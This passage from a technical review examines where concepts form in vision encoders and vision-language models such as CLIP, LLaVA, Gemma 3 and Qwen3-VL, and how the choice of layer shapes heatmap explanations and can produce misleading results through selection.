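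GPT-5 had a hint in these tests, such as "What animal is in the image". With only four seasons to choose from, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Without hints, only animals were reliably recognisable. Some images contained the written name of the concept instead of a picture, and the paper doesn't report how many. Those images show that the model links written words to text tokens, but not that it links an animal's appearance to its name.

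A simpler test in the paper used 100 photos of apples and 100 of oranges. In layers 1 to 15 and 22 to 34 of Gemma 3 4B, the vector for "apple" was closer to the apple photos than to the orange photos, and the reverse was true for "orange". In layers 16 to 21, both words were closer to random noise than to either fruit. The result in the first 15 layers supports the claim of early alignment with ordinary photos, though for only two concepts.

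Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, found much weaker early alignment in Gemma 3 27B, whose language model has 62 layers. They computed one vector from text and one from images for each of 150 concepts. At layer 13, the text vector closest to an image vector represented the same concept in only 4% of cases, compared with 67% at layer 53. Random matching would give 0.7%.

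Finding the right word among 150 is harder than choosing between apple and orange, so a weak early alignment could produce both results. The text vectors also differed. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues took theirs from the last token of the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept. The paper on early alignment used the tokens of the word itself, because in early layers the model has not yet passed much information about the word to other tokens. Using the last token could therefore account for some of the low early score.

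The evidence is compatible with image and text vectors partly matching from the first language-model layers, at least for some concepts, and matching more closely in later layers. The partial match may be too weak for the two kinds of vector to work interchangeably in the model. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues added text vectors to the image tokens, the model didn't report seeing the concept at any layer or strength they tried.

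### Injecting a concept into the encoder

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also intervened in the vision encoder itself, a SigLIP model with 27 layers. For each concept, they averaged the encoder's tokens for a generated picture of it and subtracted the average over all the concepts' pictures. This gave a direction v of length 1. While the model processed a plain grey image, they added the direction to its tokens:

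h ← h + α |h| v

If α is 1, the addition is as long as the token. They then asked Gemma 3 27B to name the main object.

The model named the injected concept in up to 37% of trials at layer 19 of 27 and up to 43% at layer 26. Injecting random directions never produced this result. The prompt told the model that an experimenter might have inserted a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. When the injection was in the encoder, the model never reported a thought and described the concept only as something visible.

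This is good evidence that the layers after the injection can turn such a direction into a report of the concept. The 43% figure came from an α of 1, which is a large change, and the grey image had no content to compete with the injected direction. The result doesn't show that the model needs the direction to recognise a dog in a real photo. It also gives no information about location, because averaging over tokens removes the object's position.

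A direction added later passes through fewer layers that could weaken it, so the slightly higher figure at layer 26 doesn't mean that the concept forms between layers 19 and 26. A failed injection would also be hard to interpret, as results from the language model show. Adding image-based directions to its image tokens worked at layers 5 and 21 of 62 but failed at the point where the encoder's output enters the language model. All the visual information passes through that point, and the model correctly named 147 of the 150 pictures without any injection, so the concepts must have been there in some form.

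### Circuits in CLIP

Circuit studies follow a concept through several layers. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, studied how CLIP ViT-B/32 recognises abstract ideas in icons, such as anger in a picture of a face and flames. In each layer, they trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the MLP's output from its input. Its features can therefore stand in for the MLP's computation. The influence of feature s on a later feature t is

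A = a_s × ∂a_t/∂a_s

where a is a feature's activation. This is the same product that input × gradient maps use, so circuits and attribution maps may share some errors.

The researchers started with a credit of 1 at the final score and passed it back through the encoder's features, dividing it at each step according to the features' positive influences. In the 12-layer encoder, the credit was highest in layers 1–2 and 5–6 and fell sharply after layer 7. This is compatible with direct effects coming mainly from the last four attention layers, because a layer's credit also includes its influence through later layers.

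Some of the concentration in early layers follows from the way this measure works. Suppose a network has three layers, and the score gets half its credit from layer 3 and half directly from layer 2. If layer 3 depends only on layer 2, and layer 2 only on layer 1, then the totals are:

| Layer | Credit received | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 from the score | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 from the score and 0.5 from layer 3 | 1 |
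| 1 | 1 from layer 2 | 1 |

Layer 1 gets twice as much credit as layer 3, although it contributes nothing directly. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the measure counts the same credit again at each earlier depth. The totals are therefore poor evidence that most of the recognition happens early, though double counting alone doesn't explain why the credit peaks again at layers 5–6.

The types of feature within each layer are more informative about concepts. Features for colours, shapes and other simple properties received the largest share of the credit at every depth. The shares for objects, abstract ideas and written text grew gradually with depth. Three people checked a sample of the automatic type labels, which matched the majority's choice in 84.6% of the cases where there was a majority.

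Individual paths through the network didn't all follow this order. On some, the features became steadily closer in meaning to the target concept, while on others they were closest early on, or moved away and came back. For icons made up mainly of the written word, a separate path led from simple visual features to features for text.

To test whether CLIP uses the circuits, Ding and colleagues added noise to the features on the paths with the most credit. Fairly strong noise on features that held half of the credit reduced the probability of the correct concept about sevenfold. The same noise on a matched random selection of features had an effect several orders of magnitude smaller. Features outside the circuit also mattered, since keeping the circuit plus the most active 3% to 4% of the other features nearly restored the original score.

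This result supports the claim that CLIP uses the disrupted features, but they came from many layers at once, so the result doesn't show which depth matters most. The study also averaged activations over patches, so it can't show where in the icon the information was. Icons are much simpler than photos, and a cluttered scene might need more processing before objects become recognisable.

### Sudden or gradual formation

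Most of this evidence points to gradual change across the layers. Neurons labelled with colours are slowly replaced by neurons labelled with objects, and the mix of feature types in CLIP's circuits shifts without a clear step. However, the number of different neuron labels in DINOv2 rose sharply in the last of its 12 layers, and the share of live [CLS] features in CLIP tripled between layers 7 and 10 of 12.

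An average that rises gradually can hide sudden changes in individual concepts. Suppose ten concepts each form completely within a single layer, one at each layer from 2 to 11 of a 12-layer encoder. The average would rise by 10 percentage points per layer, although no concept formed gradually. The neuron labels and circuits combine many concepts in this way, so they can't rule out that "dog" forms abruptly.

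Conversely, a readout can make a small change look abrupt. If it counts a concept as present only when the concept's name is among the ten best words, the result could jump from 0% to 100% when the name moves from eleventh place to tenth. Researchers could avoid both problems by plotting the strength of a single concept at every layer, without a cut-off, for many photos that contain it and many that don't. They could then remove the concept at each layer in turn and measure how much the model's score drops, to find out when the model starts to depend on it. None of these studies combined the two measurements for single concepts across all the layers of a vision encoder.

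## Encoder layers in models that generate text

A model that answers questions about an image has two stacks of layers, one in the vision encoder and one in the language model. LLaVA-1.5, for example, has 24 encoder layers and, in its 7B version, 32 language-model layers. Papers often refer only to "layer 14", which could be in either stack. Models also differ in where the two stacks connect, and a heatmap from an encoder layer whose output never reaches the language model can't explain the answer.

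### Which encoder layers the language model reads

LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch tokens from layer 23 of CLIP's 24-layer encoder. *GalLoP* (2024) describes the patch tokens from the last layer as low in quality, since CLIP's training supervises only [CLS]. *Instruction-Guided Fusion of Multi-Layer Visual Features in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared layers by training five versions of LLaVA, each using one encoder layer (6, 12, 18, 23 or 24). Layer 23 was best overall. Layer 24 was best for questions that need knowledge, layer 18 for charts and written text, and layer 12 for fine-grained details. Layer 6 was the only one that wasn't best in any category. Each version learned to use its own layer, so the results don't show how much the standard LLaVA depends on what layer 12 computes.

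The gradient of LLaVA's answer is exactly zero throughout encoder layer 24 because nothing computed there reaches the language model. LLaVA also leaves out [CLS] and uses only the 576 patch tokens from the 24 × 24 grid. After layer 23, the answer therefore depends on the patch tokens and not on [CLS], whereas the reverse is true at the end of CLIP. A direct-contribution map covers only [CLS], so it can't explain LLaVA's answer even though the encoder comes from CLIP.

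Some newer models read several encoder layers. *DeepStack* (2024) introduced the idea of adding different image tokens at different language-model layers. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-VL adapts this by taking tokens from three intermediate encoder layers as well as the last one. Small networks called mergers convert each set, and the model adds the three intermediate sets to the tokens in the first three language-model layers. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) lists the exact positions, and *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) gives the number of language-model layers in the smaller Qwen3-VL models.

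| Model | Encoder layers read at the input | Encoder layers added later | Where the later tokens enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 23 of 24 | None | |
| Original DeepStack 7B | 23 of 24 | 23 of 24, from enlarged crops | After language-model layers 1–4 of 32 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 24 of 24 | 6, 12 and 18 of 24 | After language-model layers 1–3 of 36 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27 of 27 | 9, 17 and 25 of 27 | After language-model layers 1–3 of 36 |

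These shortcuts can change a final-score map by themselves. Let g_l be the gradient of the answer's log-probability at the tokens leaving encoder layer l. In Qwen3-VL-8B,

g_17 = J_18ᵀ g_18 + M_17ᵀ h_2

where J_18 is the derivative of encoder layer 18, M_17 is the derivative of the merger that reads layer 17, and h_2 is the gradient where that merger's output enters the language model. The second term has no counterpart at encoder layer 18, which has no shortcut. A map could therefore change between encoder layers 17 and 18 of 27 because of the wiring, even if no concept formed there.

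The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* tested the shortcuts on an internal model and found that they raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 74.7 to 76.0. The gain shows that the shortcuts help overall, but it doesn't show how much a particular answer depends on them.

### Which inputs drive the answer

In November 2026, Du and colleagues published a test of this dependence. They call the language model's input the "main entry" and the places where the model receives further image tokens the "later entries". All the entries normally receive features from the same photo. The researchers recoloured a red object blue and gave the edited version to only the main entry or only the later entries, replacing just the tokens that overlapped the object's bounding box. They then asked the model what colour the object was. If the answer changed to blue, the altered entry had determined it.

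The test used 64 photos with two recoloured objects each, which makes 128 edits. The table shows the number of answers that changed to blue, excluding photos for which a model gave an unusable answer.

| Model | Only the main entry altered | Only the later entries altered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81 of 124 | 0 of 124 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93 of 126 | 0 of 126 |
| Granite Vision 4.1-4B | 24 of 128 | 34 of 128 |
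| Original DeepStack 7B | 6 of 128 | 80 of 128 |

Questions about the other, unchanged object served as a control, and at most four of those answers changed in any condition. The pattern for Qwen3-VL and DeepStack remained when the researchers scaled the changes at the two kinds of entry to a similar size.

Comparing Qwen3-VL with DeepStack does not compare encoder depths, because DeepStack's later entries contain higher-resolution crops from the same encoder layer as its main entry. In Qwen3-VL, all four sets of tokens cover the same grid and differ in encoder depth, so its result is more relevant here. Du and colleagues altered the three later entries together in this test, so the photo results don't separate the effects of encoder layers 9, 17 and 25.

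Qwen3-VL's later entries still had some influence. Altering them raised the log-odds of "blue" by 0.69 in the 8B model and 1.30 in the 32B model, relative to the control question, while altering the main entry raised them by about 18 and 21. The later entries had more influence when the main entry received a poorer image. In a test with striped shapes, conflicting later features changed 20% of Qwen3-VL-32B's answers when the main image was sharp and 81% when it was slightly blurred. Without a conflict, the model answered every question correctly at that level of blur.

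An entry that wins a conflict may still be unnecessary. To test this, Du and colleagues replaced an entry's features with zeros and asked 1,838 questions about the attributes of objects in 1,000 new photos (999 for Granite).

| Entries kept | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Granite | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.5% | 72.8% | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| Main only | 72.2% | 71.9% | 51.6% | 77.9% |
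| Later only | 54.5% | 67.6% | 11.7% | 76.1% |
| None | 31.6% | 43.2% | 1.0% | 11.5% |

DeepStack followed its later entries in the conflict test but lost only 1.6 points without them. Using the main entry's average features as the replacement, instead of zeros, raised the "later only" score to 69.8% for Granite and lowered it to 29.4% for DeepStack.

For a question about colour in a clear photo, the last encoder layer therefore seems to supply most of what Qwen3-VL uses. Layers 9, 17 and 25 still have indirect effects through the main entry, but the study measured only their shortcuts. The evidence on photos is limited to changes from red to blue.

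### From an answer word to image patches

To explain the word "dog" in an answer, a researcher has to connect it to the image tokens in the language model and then connect those tokens to patches in the encoder. If a_j is the importance of image token j for the word, and R_jp is the share of that token that came from patch p, the value for the patch is

m_p = Σ_j a_j R_jp

The importance a_j often comes from attention. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) combines the language model's attention over all heads and layers, then places it on the encoder's patch grid. The paper checks the resulting maps with a deletion test on questions about charts.

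Placing the values on the grid assumes that each image token describes only the patch or patches at its own position, so R_jp in the formula is zero for every other patch. *Beyond Static Cropping* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly, saying that the sequence of image tokens can be folded back into the original grid. The tokens do keep their order, but the encoder may have moved information between them. Qwen3-VL also merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder tokens into one, so a map from its language model can't separate the four.

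Suppose that "dog" gives a weight of 0.7 to a token in the sky and 0.3 to a token on the dog. If 80% of the sky token's content came from the dog, and the dog token's content is entirely local, the two methods give:

| Method | Dog | Sky |
|---|---|---|
| Matching positions | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Tracing through the encoder | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The assumption is also needed inside the language model, because image tokens can exchange information there too. At language-model layer 20 of 32, attention to an image token may draw on information the token has gained since leaving the encoder. For objects in LLaVA-1.5, matching positions is probably a reasonable approximation, since Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that replacing the tokens on an object removed most of the model's ability to name it. The approximation is less certain for information about the whole scene.

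Gradients can be computed directly from the answer back to a chosen encoder layer, without estimating R separately. But the result is a final-score map at that layer, and displaying it as a picture still requires matching the layer's positions to positions in the image.

### Tracing image tokens in Gemma 3

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, estimated R from the encoder's attention. They split the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B's 34 language-model layers into features with transcoders, and wanted to know what each feature responded to. For a text token, they could read the surrounding words. A feature that was active on image token 57 was harder to interpret, so they made a heatmap of where that token had gathered its information:

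1. Take the last K layers of the SigLIP encoder.
2. In each layer, keep the fraction q of attention heads with the lowest average entropy, and average their attention matrices.
3. Combine the layers with attention rollout.
4. Pool the positions in blocks of b × b, enlarge the result to the size of the image and normalise it.

Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention. It is 0 if all the weight is on one patch, and ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 if the head spreads the weight evenly over the encoder's 64 × 64 patches. Keeping heads with low entropy gives sharper maps, but a head that always attends to the same global token also has low entropy, so this rule could select heads that reveal little about a particular token's content.

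Yang and colleagues don't report K, q or b, although each affects the map. Rollout's identity matrix gives the token's previous version a weight of at least one half at every layer. After K layers, the share of the weight that has stayed in place through these connections alone is at least 0.5^K, which is 50% for K = 1, 3% for K = 5 and 0.1% for K = 10. With a small K, the map therefore always has a bright spot at the token's own position, regardless of what the encoder computes. A small K also leaves most of the encoder untraced. With K = 5, the map goes back only to the tokens entering encoder layer 23 of 27, and those tokens have to be matched to image patches by position to cover the first 22 layers.

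Blocks of 4 × 4 patches are a natural choice, because Gemma pools its 4,096 patch tokens into 256 before passing them to the language model. The order of multiplication also needs checking. The published formula puts the earliest layer on the left, whereas tracing an output token backwards requires the latest layer there. This may be only a notation error, but the two orders generally give different maps.

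Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the maps sometimes failed to locate the relevant regions. The maps helped people label the features, while separate interventions on the features tested the circuits. In one test, suppressing features for Mars and activating features for Earth changed the model's output to concepts related to Earth.

The circuits start at the image tokens. When Gemma counted five fingers on a six-fingered hand, the researchers found no feature for "six" in the language model. They couldn't tell whether the encoder had failed to represent the sixth finger or the language model had not used that information.

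### The best depth inside the language model

The choice of layer also matters for a_j, the importance of each image token to a word. *VIGOR* measured this with 1,000 photos and 31,433 masks for 3,011 concepts, which include colours, textures, objects and actions. It gave 26 models, with 1 to 38 billion parameters, the same caption for each photo. For every concept word, it compared the attention from the word to the image tokens with the concept's mask. The main score was average precision, which is high if the pixels inside the mask rank above those outside it.

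Averaged over all the models, precision peaked between the middle and the end of the language model, then fell sharply. The main results hide this pattern because they average the attention over all layers and heads. With that averaging, the best model, InternVL3.5-14B, reached 31.2% precision, compared with 5.8% for random maps.

These are language-model layers, so the rise can't show where the encoder formed a concept. In Qwen3-VL, early changes may also reflect the extra image tokens added in the first three language-model layers.

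*VIGOR* used attention because it matched the masks better than the alternatives. For InternVL3.5-14B, Grad-CAM reached 17.1% and a method that decodes words from the image tokens reached 14.7%. However, the comparison may favour attention because some of the masks, especially those for colours and edges, came from the attention maps of other vision-language models. *VIGOR* also measures localisation rather than faithfulness, so its peak may not be where the answer depends most on the image.

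Zhu and colleagues argue that no single language-model layer is best for every question. They compare the attention to the image with and without the question, just before the model starts its answer. For each head h in layer l, they compute

A_lh = ReLU( attention with question − attention without question )

score_lh = |A_lh|

where |A_lh| is the vector's length. They average the scores of the highest-scoring heads and choose the layer with the highest average. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, the scores peaked sharply at language-model layer 14. On A-OKVQA, which requires knowledge and reasoning, the later layers scored higher.

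This shift shows that different questions change attention at different depths, but not that the attention is correct. The score also favours concentrated changes. Adding 0.4 to a single patch gives a score of 0.4, while spreading the same increase evenly over 16 patches gives 0.1.

A better test is whether the chosen layer improves the answers. Zhu and colleagues cropped the photo around the area that the map highlighted and ran the model on the crop. On TextVQA, which asks about written text in photos, the accuracies were:

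| Version | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|
| No cropping | 42.8% | 60.4% |
| Cropping with language-model layer 14 | 47.3% | 62.5% |
| Cropping with a layer chosen for each question | 49.3% | 64.3% |
| Chosen layer and adjusted word probabilities | 53.9% | 65.4% |

Choosing the layer added about two points to the gain from cropping. The last row also includes a separate step, which favours words that become less likely when the highlighted patches are hidden, so that row's extra gain is not evidence about the choice of layer.

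### Subtracting an early map from a late one

Attention maps in the language model often highlight the same irrelevant spots in many layers. In *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) marked the relevant regions and these distracting spots in 1,000 TextVQA examples. In LLaVA-1.5, attention to the relevant regions gradually increased over the 32 language-model layers, while attention to the distracting spots stayed high throughout.

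The method subtracts an early map from a late one to remove the part that stays constant across layers. Suppose an airline's logo has a weight of 0.02 in the early map and 0.10 in the late one, while an irrelevant part of the plane's tail has 0.15 in both. The late map is brightest on the tail, but after subtraction the logo has 0.08 and the tail has 0. The method would also remove a relevant region if the early layer already gave it the same weight as the late layer.

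To choose the early layer, Song and colleagues look for the attention map that differs most from the late one. They use the Hellinger distance between the two sets of weights, p and q:

H = (1/√2) √( Σ_j (√p_j − √q_j)² )

The distance is 0 for identical maps and 1 for maps that share no patches. When the method could choose any layer, it usually chose language-model layer 2, as it did for more than 86% of the examples in DocVQA, a set of questions about documents. Restricting the choice to layers where the model seemed to combine image and text gave the best accuracy. The late layer is less clearly defined, because Song and colleagues call it the final layer but set it to 28 in their formula, although LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers.

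They then gave the model both the original photo and the highlighted part. The table shows average accuracy over seven benchmarks and includes, for comparison, ViCrop, an earlier method that uses a fixed language-model layer to crop the photo.

| Model | Original photo only | ViCrop | Subtracted maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 56.3% | 57.6% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-Next | 66.2% | 67.4% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 75.2% | 77.3% | 77.7% |

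The gain over ViCrop ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 points. Neither method's results show how much the model would gain from a second look at a random region, so the full improvement over the original photo does not measure the map's quality.

To find the layers where image and text combine, Song and colleagues set the image tokens to zero at one language-model layer at a time in seven models. Accuracy fell sharply at a few of roughly the first 20 layers and was mostly stable after that. In LLaVA-1.5 and three other models, it fell again at a late layer, such as layer 29. The researchers interpret this late drop as a sign that the model reviews the image before it answers.

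The late drop, at language-model layer 29, could instead come from the disruption that masking causes. If the zeros carry forward, masking the image at layer 25 also removes what layer 29 would have used. Masking at layer 25 should then do at least as much damage as masking at layer 29, unless disruption explains the later drop. If the original tokens return after the masked layer, the result fits better with the model using the image a second time. Whether the tokens were restored is unclear from the description of the experiment.

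## How far the choice of layer decides the explanation

Almost every method described so far requires the researcher to choose one or more layers before producing a map. If maps from different layers differ a lot, a map may reflect that choice as much as it reflects the model.

### More than 100 maps for one photo

Wall and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps of their terrier photo at each of the 12 layers of ViT-B/16, using every combination of the six tensors in their taxonomy and two ways of weighting the channels. This gave 12 maps per layer, or 144 in total, and they added 12 maps of raw attention. Some of these are nearly blank, but they still count well over 100 plausible maps for one model, one photo and one class.

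They also examined how papers justify the version they use. In April 2026 they searched for papers published since 2021 that mention both Grad-CAM and vision transformers, and kept about 550 from three open-access sources. Of these papers, 175 applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a transformer.

| What the paper cites for its method | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
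| A transformer version that it used, or its own justification | 26 | 15% |
| A transformer version, without saying that it used it | 18 | 10% |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam software | 17 | 10% |
| Nothing | 13 | 7% |

These figures count citations. A paper can cite only the original method and still name its layer, so some of the 101 papers' heatmaps may be reproducible. But when a paper leaves out the layer or the tensor, readers can't get it from the original method, because that method was designed for a different kind of network. There is no standard version to use instead. Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 described their own version and the other 13 reused one of those.

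Of the 175 papers, 135 used the maps only as illustrations, 17 used them for quantitative analysis, and 23 built them into a larger system, for instance to produce a first outline of an object. In those 23, choosing a different layer could change what the system does as well as how a figure looks.

### The search for a baseline layer

Trying many layers can be reasonable. Bousselham and colleagues searched the layers of ViT-B/16 for the best Grad-CAM baseline to compare with LeGrad, and used layer 8 of 12. The baseline scored 8.7 on OpenImagesV7, compared with 48.4 for LeGrad. The search gave the baseline an advantage, so an unlucky choice of layer can't explain the gap.

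The search covered only some of the options. The baseline used the tokens that leave the layer (F6 in the taxonomy) and averaged the gradient over all of them. Leaving [CLS] out of the average lowered the score to 8.2. The other five tensors might have scored higher or lower. Bousselham and colleagues also don't report scores for the other 11 layers, so we can't tell how much the choice of layer 8 mattered.

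Other papers use the name Grad-CAM for a different baseline. Wall and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, who applied Grad-CAM to the attention of [CLS] in the last layer because that was the best way they had found to use it. A method that outperforms Grad-CAM on the tokens of layer 8 therefore may not outperform it on the attention of layer 12.

### When another layer changes the result

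A map for "terrier" should usually differ from a map for "barbell". Williamson, Ji and Dwyer tested this on convolutional networks in *CASE* (2025). For each photo, they made maps for the network's two highest-ranked classes and measured the overlap between the brightest 5% of pixels in each map. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%.

The paper that introduced CASE first made the maps for DenseNet-201 at the last convolution. All six methods passed its class-sensitivity test there, including Grad-CAM, and DenseNet looked like the most class-sensitive of the four networks tested. The paper then moved to "norm5", a normalisation step just before the network's final pooling. Only two methods still passed: ScoreCAM and CASE, which removes the part of the gradient that the target class shares with similar classes. Grad-CAM failed, as it had on the other three networks.

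Williamson and colleagues attribute the difference to sparse, selective features. Fewer than 20 channels per class were active at the last convolution, compared with about 1,050 at norm5. But much of this gap comes from the design of DenseNet-201, in which each layer adds 32 channels to those from earlier layers. The last convolution therefore has only 32 channels to activate, while norm5 receives all 1,920. F5 and F6 differ in a similar way, since F5 contains what an MLP adds and F6 contains the running sum.

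A map from the last convolution shows only the evidence that passes through that layer's 32 channels, although the classifier uses all 1,920. Such a map can be specific to a class and still leave out most of the evidence. Williamson and colleagues repeated only the class test at norm5, so their results don't show which layer gives the more faithful maps.

Their results for another network, VGG-19, show that the two properties can conflict. Covering the brightest 5% of pixels in LayerCAM's maps lowered the network's confidence by 0.154 on average, compared with 0.132 for CASE, but only CASE passed the class test. Fur can be strong evidence for both a terrier and a poodle, so a map that omits shared evidence is missing part of what the model used. Choosing the layer where the classes look most different could have the same drawback.

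*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) compares layers in a vision transformer, but scores concepts rather than heatmaps. For a concept such as "floppy ears", it averages the patch tokens on image segments that show the concept and subtracts the average for segments that show other concepts. It ranks these vectors by importance to a class, then reveals or masks the matching parts of the image in that order. The last column shows how closely the vectors match new segments of the same concept.

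| Layer of ViT-B | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Match with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 12 | 34.9 | 11.0 | 0.49 |
| 6 of 12 | 35.4 | 10.4 | 0.54 |
| 12 of 12 | 32.4 | 11.9 | 0.40 |

ConEx's insertion score falls by 3.0 points when layer 12 is used instead of layer 6. In the main comparison, which used layer 6, ConEx led its closest rival by 2.1 points (35.3 against 33.2). At layer 12 it would probably have come second on insertion, though the layers were compared on a different sample of images. Layer 1 did almost as well as layer 6, perhaps because colour and texture are often enough to tell one segment from another. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the insertion scores for three late layers differed by only 0.7 points.

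### Evidence that the layer matters less

In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) found more agreement between layers. Their maps show which parts of a training photo influenced the model's prediction for a test photo. The method measures how well the gradients for the two photos align, then traces that alignment back to positions in the training photo.

Attribution maps made at the end of each of the four groups of layers in ResNet-18 all highlighted the same object. They agreed even though the method computes a new alignment score at each depth, so each map explains a different score. The maps grew smoother with depth, as expected when smaller and smaller grids are enlarged to the size of the photo. In the last group, the bright area spread beyond the object.

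The evidence comes from a figure with a single training photo of a dog, and Bacha and George didn't measure the similarity between the maps. The method also discards the sign of the gradient, so a position whose effect reversed between layers would look unchanged. ResNet-18 keeps nearby content together through most of its depth, whereas attention in a vision transformer can move content across the image in one layer. The result is good reason to doubt that changing the layer always changes the map, but it is weak evidence about CLIP.

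The small differences between layers in ConEx's ResNet-50 also suggest that the choice of layer often matters less in convolutional networks. DenseNet-201 is a clear exception, probably because the two layers compared differ so much in what they contain.

### Nine configurations and a tiny difference

A search for bias in CLIP, published online, shows how the choice of layer can produce a misleading result. The researchers suspected that CLIP focuses on women's bodies when the women are partly undressed. They used 280 photos, 140 of partly undressed women and 140 of the same women wearing shirts. They trained three sparse autoencoders at each of layers 22, 23 and 24 of CLIP's 24-layer encoder, with 8, 16 and 32 times as many features as a token vector has dimensions.

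For each of these nine configurations, they compared the feature activations for the two groups of photos and used the results to decide which layer best captured the bias. They then planned to compare Grad-ECLIP heatmaps with hand-drawn masks. The table shows Cliff's delta, which is 0 if two groups don't differ and 1 or −1 if they don't overlap, with the p-value in brackets.

| Layer (of 24) | 8 times | 16 times | 32 times |
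|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.019 (0.012) | 0.032 (1 × 10⁻⁹) | 0.030 (7 × 10⁻¹⁷) |
| 23 | 0.005 (0.56) | 0.004 (0.46) | 0.024 (9 × 10⁻¹¹) |
| 24 | −0.015 (0.056) | −0.014 (0.009) | −0.011 (0.002) |

The researchers singled out layer 22 with the middle-sized autoencoder, partly because of its low p-value and what they considered a large effect size, r = 0.516. But r doesn't seem to be a correlation here, where 0.5 would be strong. All nine results fit the formula

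delta = 2r − 1

to within rounding, which means that r is the probability that a random value from one group is higher than a random value from the other. If the groups were identical, r would be 0.5. A value of 0.516 gives 2 × 0.516 − 1 = 0.032, so the "large" effect is close to no difference.

The p-value is probably low because the test counted features rather than photos. If two groups of n values don't differ, r varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1/√(6n). With 140 photos in each group, the standard deviation is 0.035, so an r of 0.516 is less than half a standard deviation from 0.5 and the p-value is about 0.64. With the autoencoder's 16,384 features in each group instead, the standard deviation is 0.0032, and the same r gives a p-value below one in a million.

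The reported values fit the second calculation far better, so the test probably treated each feature as a separate observation. If so, a larger autoencoder lowers the p-value even when the number of photos stays the same. At layer 22, the difference was slightly smaller for the largest autoencoder than for the middle-sized one, but the p-value was more than ten million times lower.

The direction of the result also depended on the layer. All three differences were positive at layer 22 and negative at layer 24, and at least two at each layer had p-values below 0.05. Two researchers using the same 280 photos could have reported opposite biases if one looked only at layer 22 and the other only at layer 24.

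### How selection manufactures a finding

Suppose that CLIP has no bias of the kind a researcher is looking for. A test with a threshold of 0.05 still gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the researcher runs nine independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%

If no layer has a real effect, testing 12 layers at a threshold of 0.05 gives a 46% chance of at least one false positive, and testing 144 maps gives a chance of over 99%. These figures assume independent tests. The real ones are lower because residual connections make neighbouring layers similar. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, but this would not have helped in the CLIP study, where the lowest p-values are far below the corrected threshold of 0.05 / 9 = 0.0056. The researchers would have had to count photos instead of features.

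Choosing the layer with the highest score also exaggerates the size of an effect. Suppose the true overlap between the maps and outlined dogs is 40% at all 12 layers, but a small sample of photos adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points to each layer's score. The highest of the 12 scores will be about 45% on average. If a researcher reports that score and concludes that the model represents dogs best at that layer, they are mistaking random error for a difference between layers. On new photos, the layer's overlap should fall back to about 40%.

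The same thing can happen without any statistics. A researcher who looks through 12 maps and publishes the one that covers the dog has also picked the best of 12, but by eye and without recording any scores.

### Showing every layer or choosing one in advance

The simplest remedy is to show all the layers. For ViT-B/16, this means a row of 12 small maps per photo, all made from the same tensor with the same weighting, and a graph of some measurement averaged over many photos. Readers can then see whether the published map is typical. But they can't tell from the row which map is right, and they may pick the most appealing one themselves. Showing every layer also doesn't settle which tensor and weighting to use.

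LeGrad avoids choosing a layer by averaging the maps from all of them. Bousselham and colleagues argue for this because the most active layer varied between classes and even between models of the same size. But a plain average gives more weight to layers with large gradients, whether or not their maps are faithful.

Another option is to fix the layer before looking at any maps, which works best when there is a reason for the choice in the model's design. LLaVA-1.5 passes the patch tokens from layer 23 of 24 to its language model, so that layer is the natural choice for a map of what the language model receives. Convention is a weaker reason, because the usual advice for Grad-CAM is to take the last layer, which can produce a blank map in a standard vision transformer.

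If there is no such reason, a researcher can choose the layer on one set of photos and report results on another. In the example with 12 equally good layers, the second set would give the correct figure of about 40%. The two sets need to be fully separate, so in the CLIP study both photos of the same woman would have to go into the same set.

Testing a layer on separate photos from those used to choose it protects against picking a layer that did well by luck. The layer could still be a poor choice if it was picked by the wrong standard or is used for other concepts. For example, LeGrad's signal for "person" was stronger in the middle layers than its signal for other classes, so a layer chosen on photos of dogs could work poorly on photos of people.

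### Why human outlines reward plausible maps

Researchers often choose the layer whose maps best match outlines drawn by people. That match measures localisation, and using it to choose a layer assumes that the model relies on the outlined object, which is often what the map is meant to help establish.

Suppose a model's score for "dog" depends 60% on the animal and 40% on the lead in its owner's hand. The map from layer 5 of 12 divides its brightness 60 to 40, while the map from layer 8 puts 95% on the dog. If a researcher judges the maps by how well they match an outline of the dog, layer 8 scores higher, although layer 5 describes the model correctly. Repeating the test on 1,000 photos would lead the researcher to choose the wrong layer very reliably.

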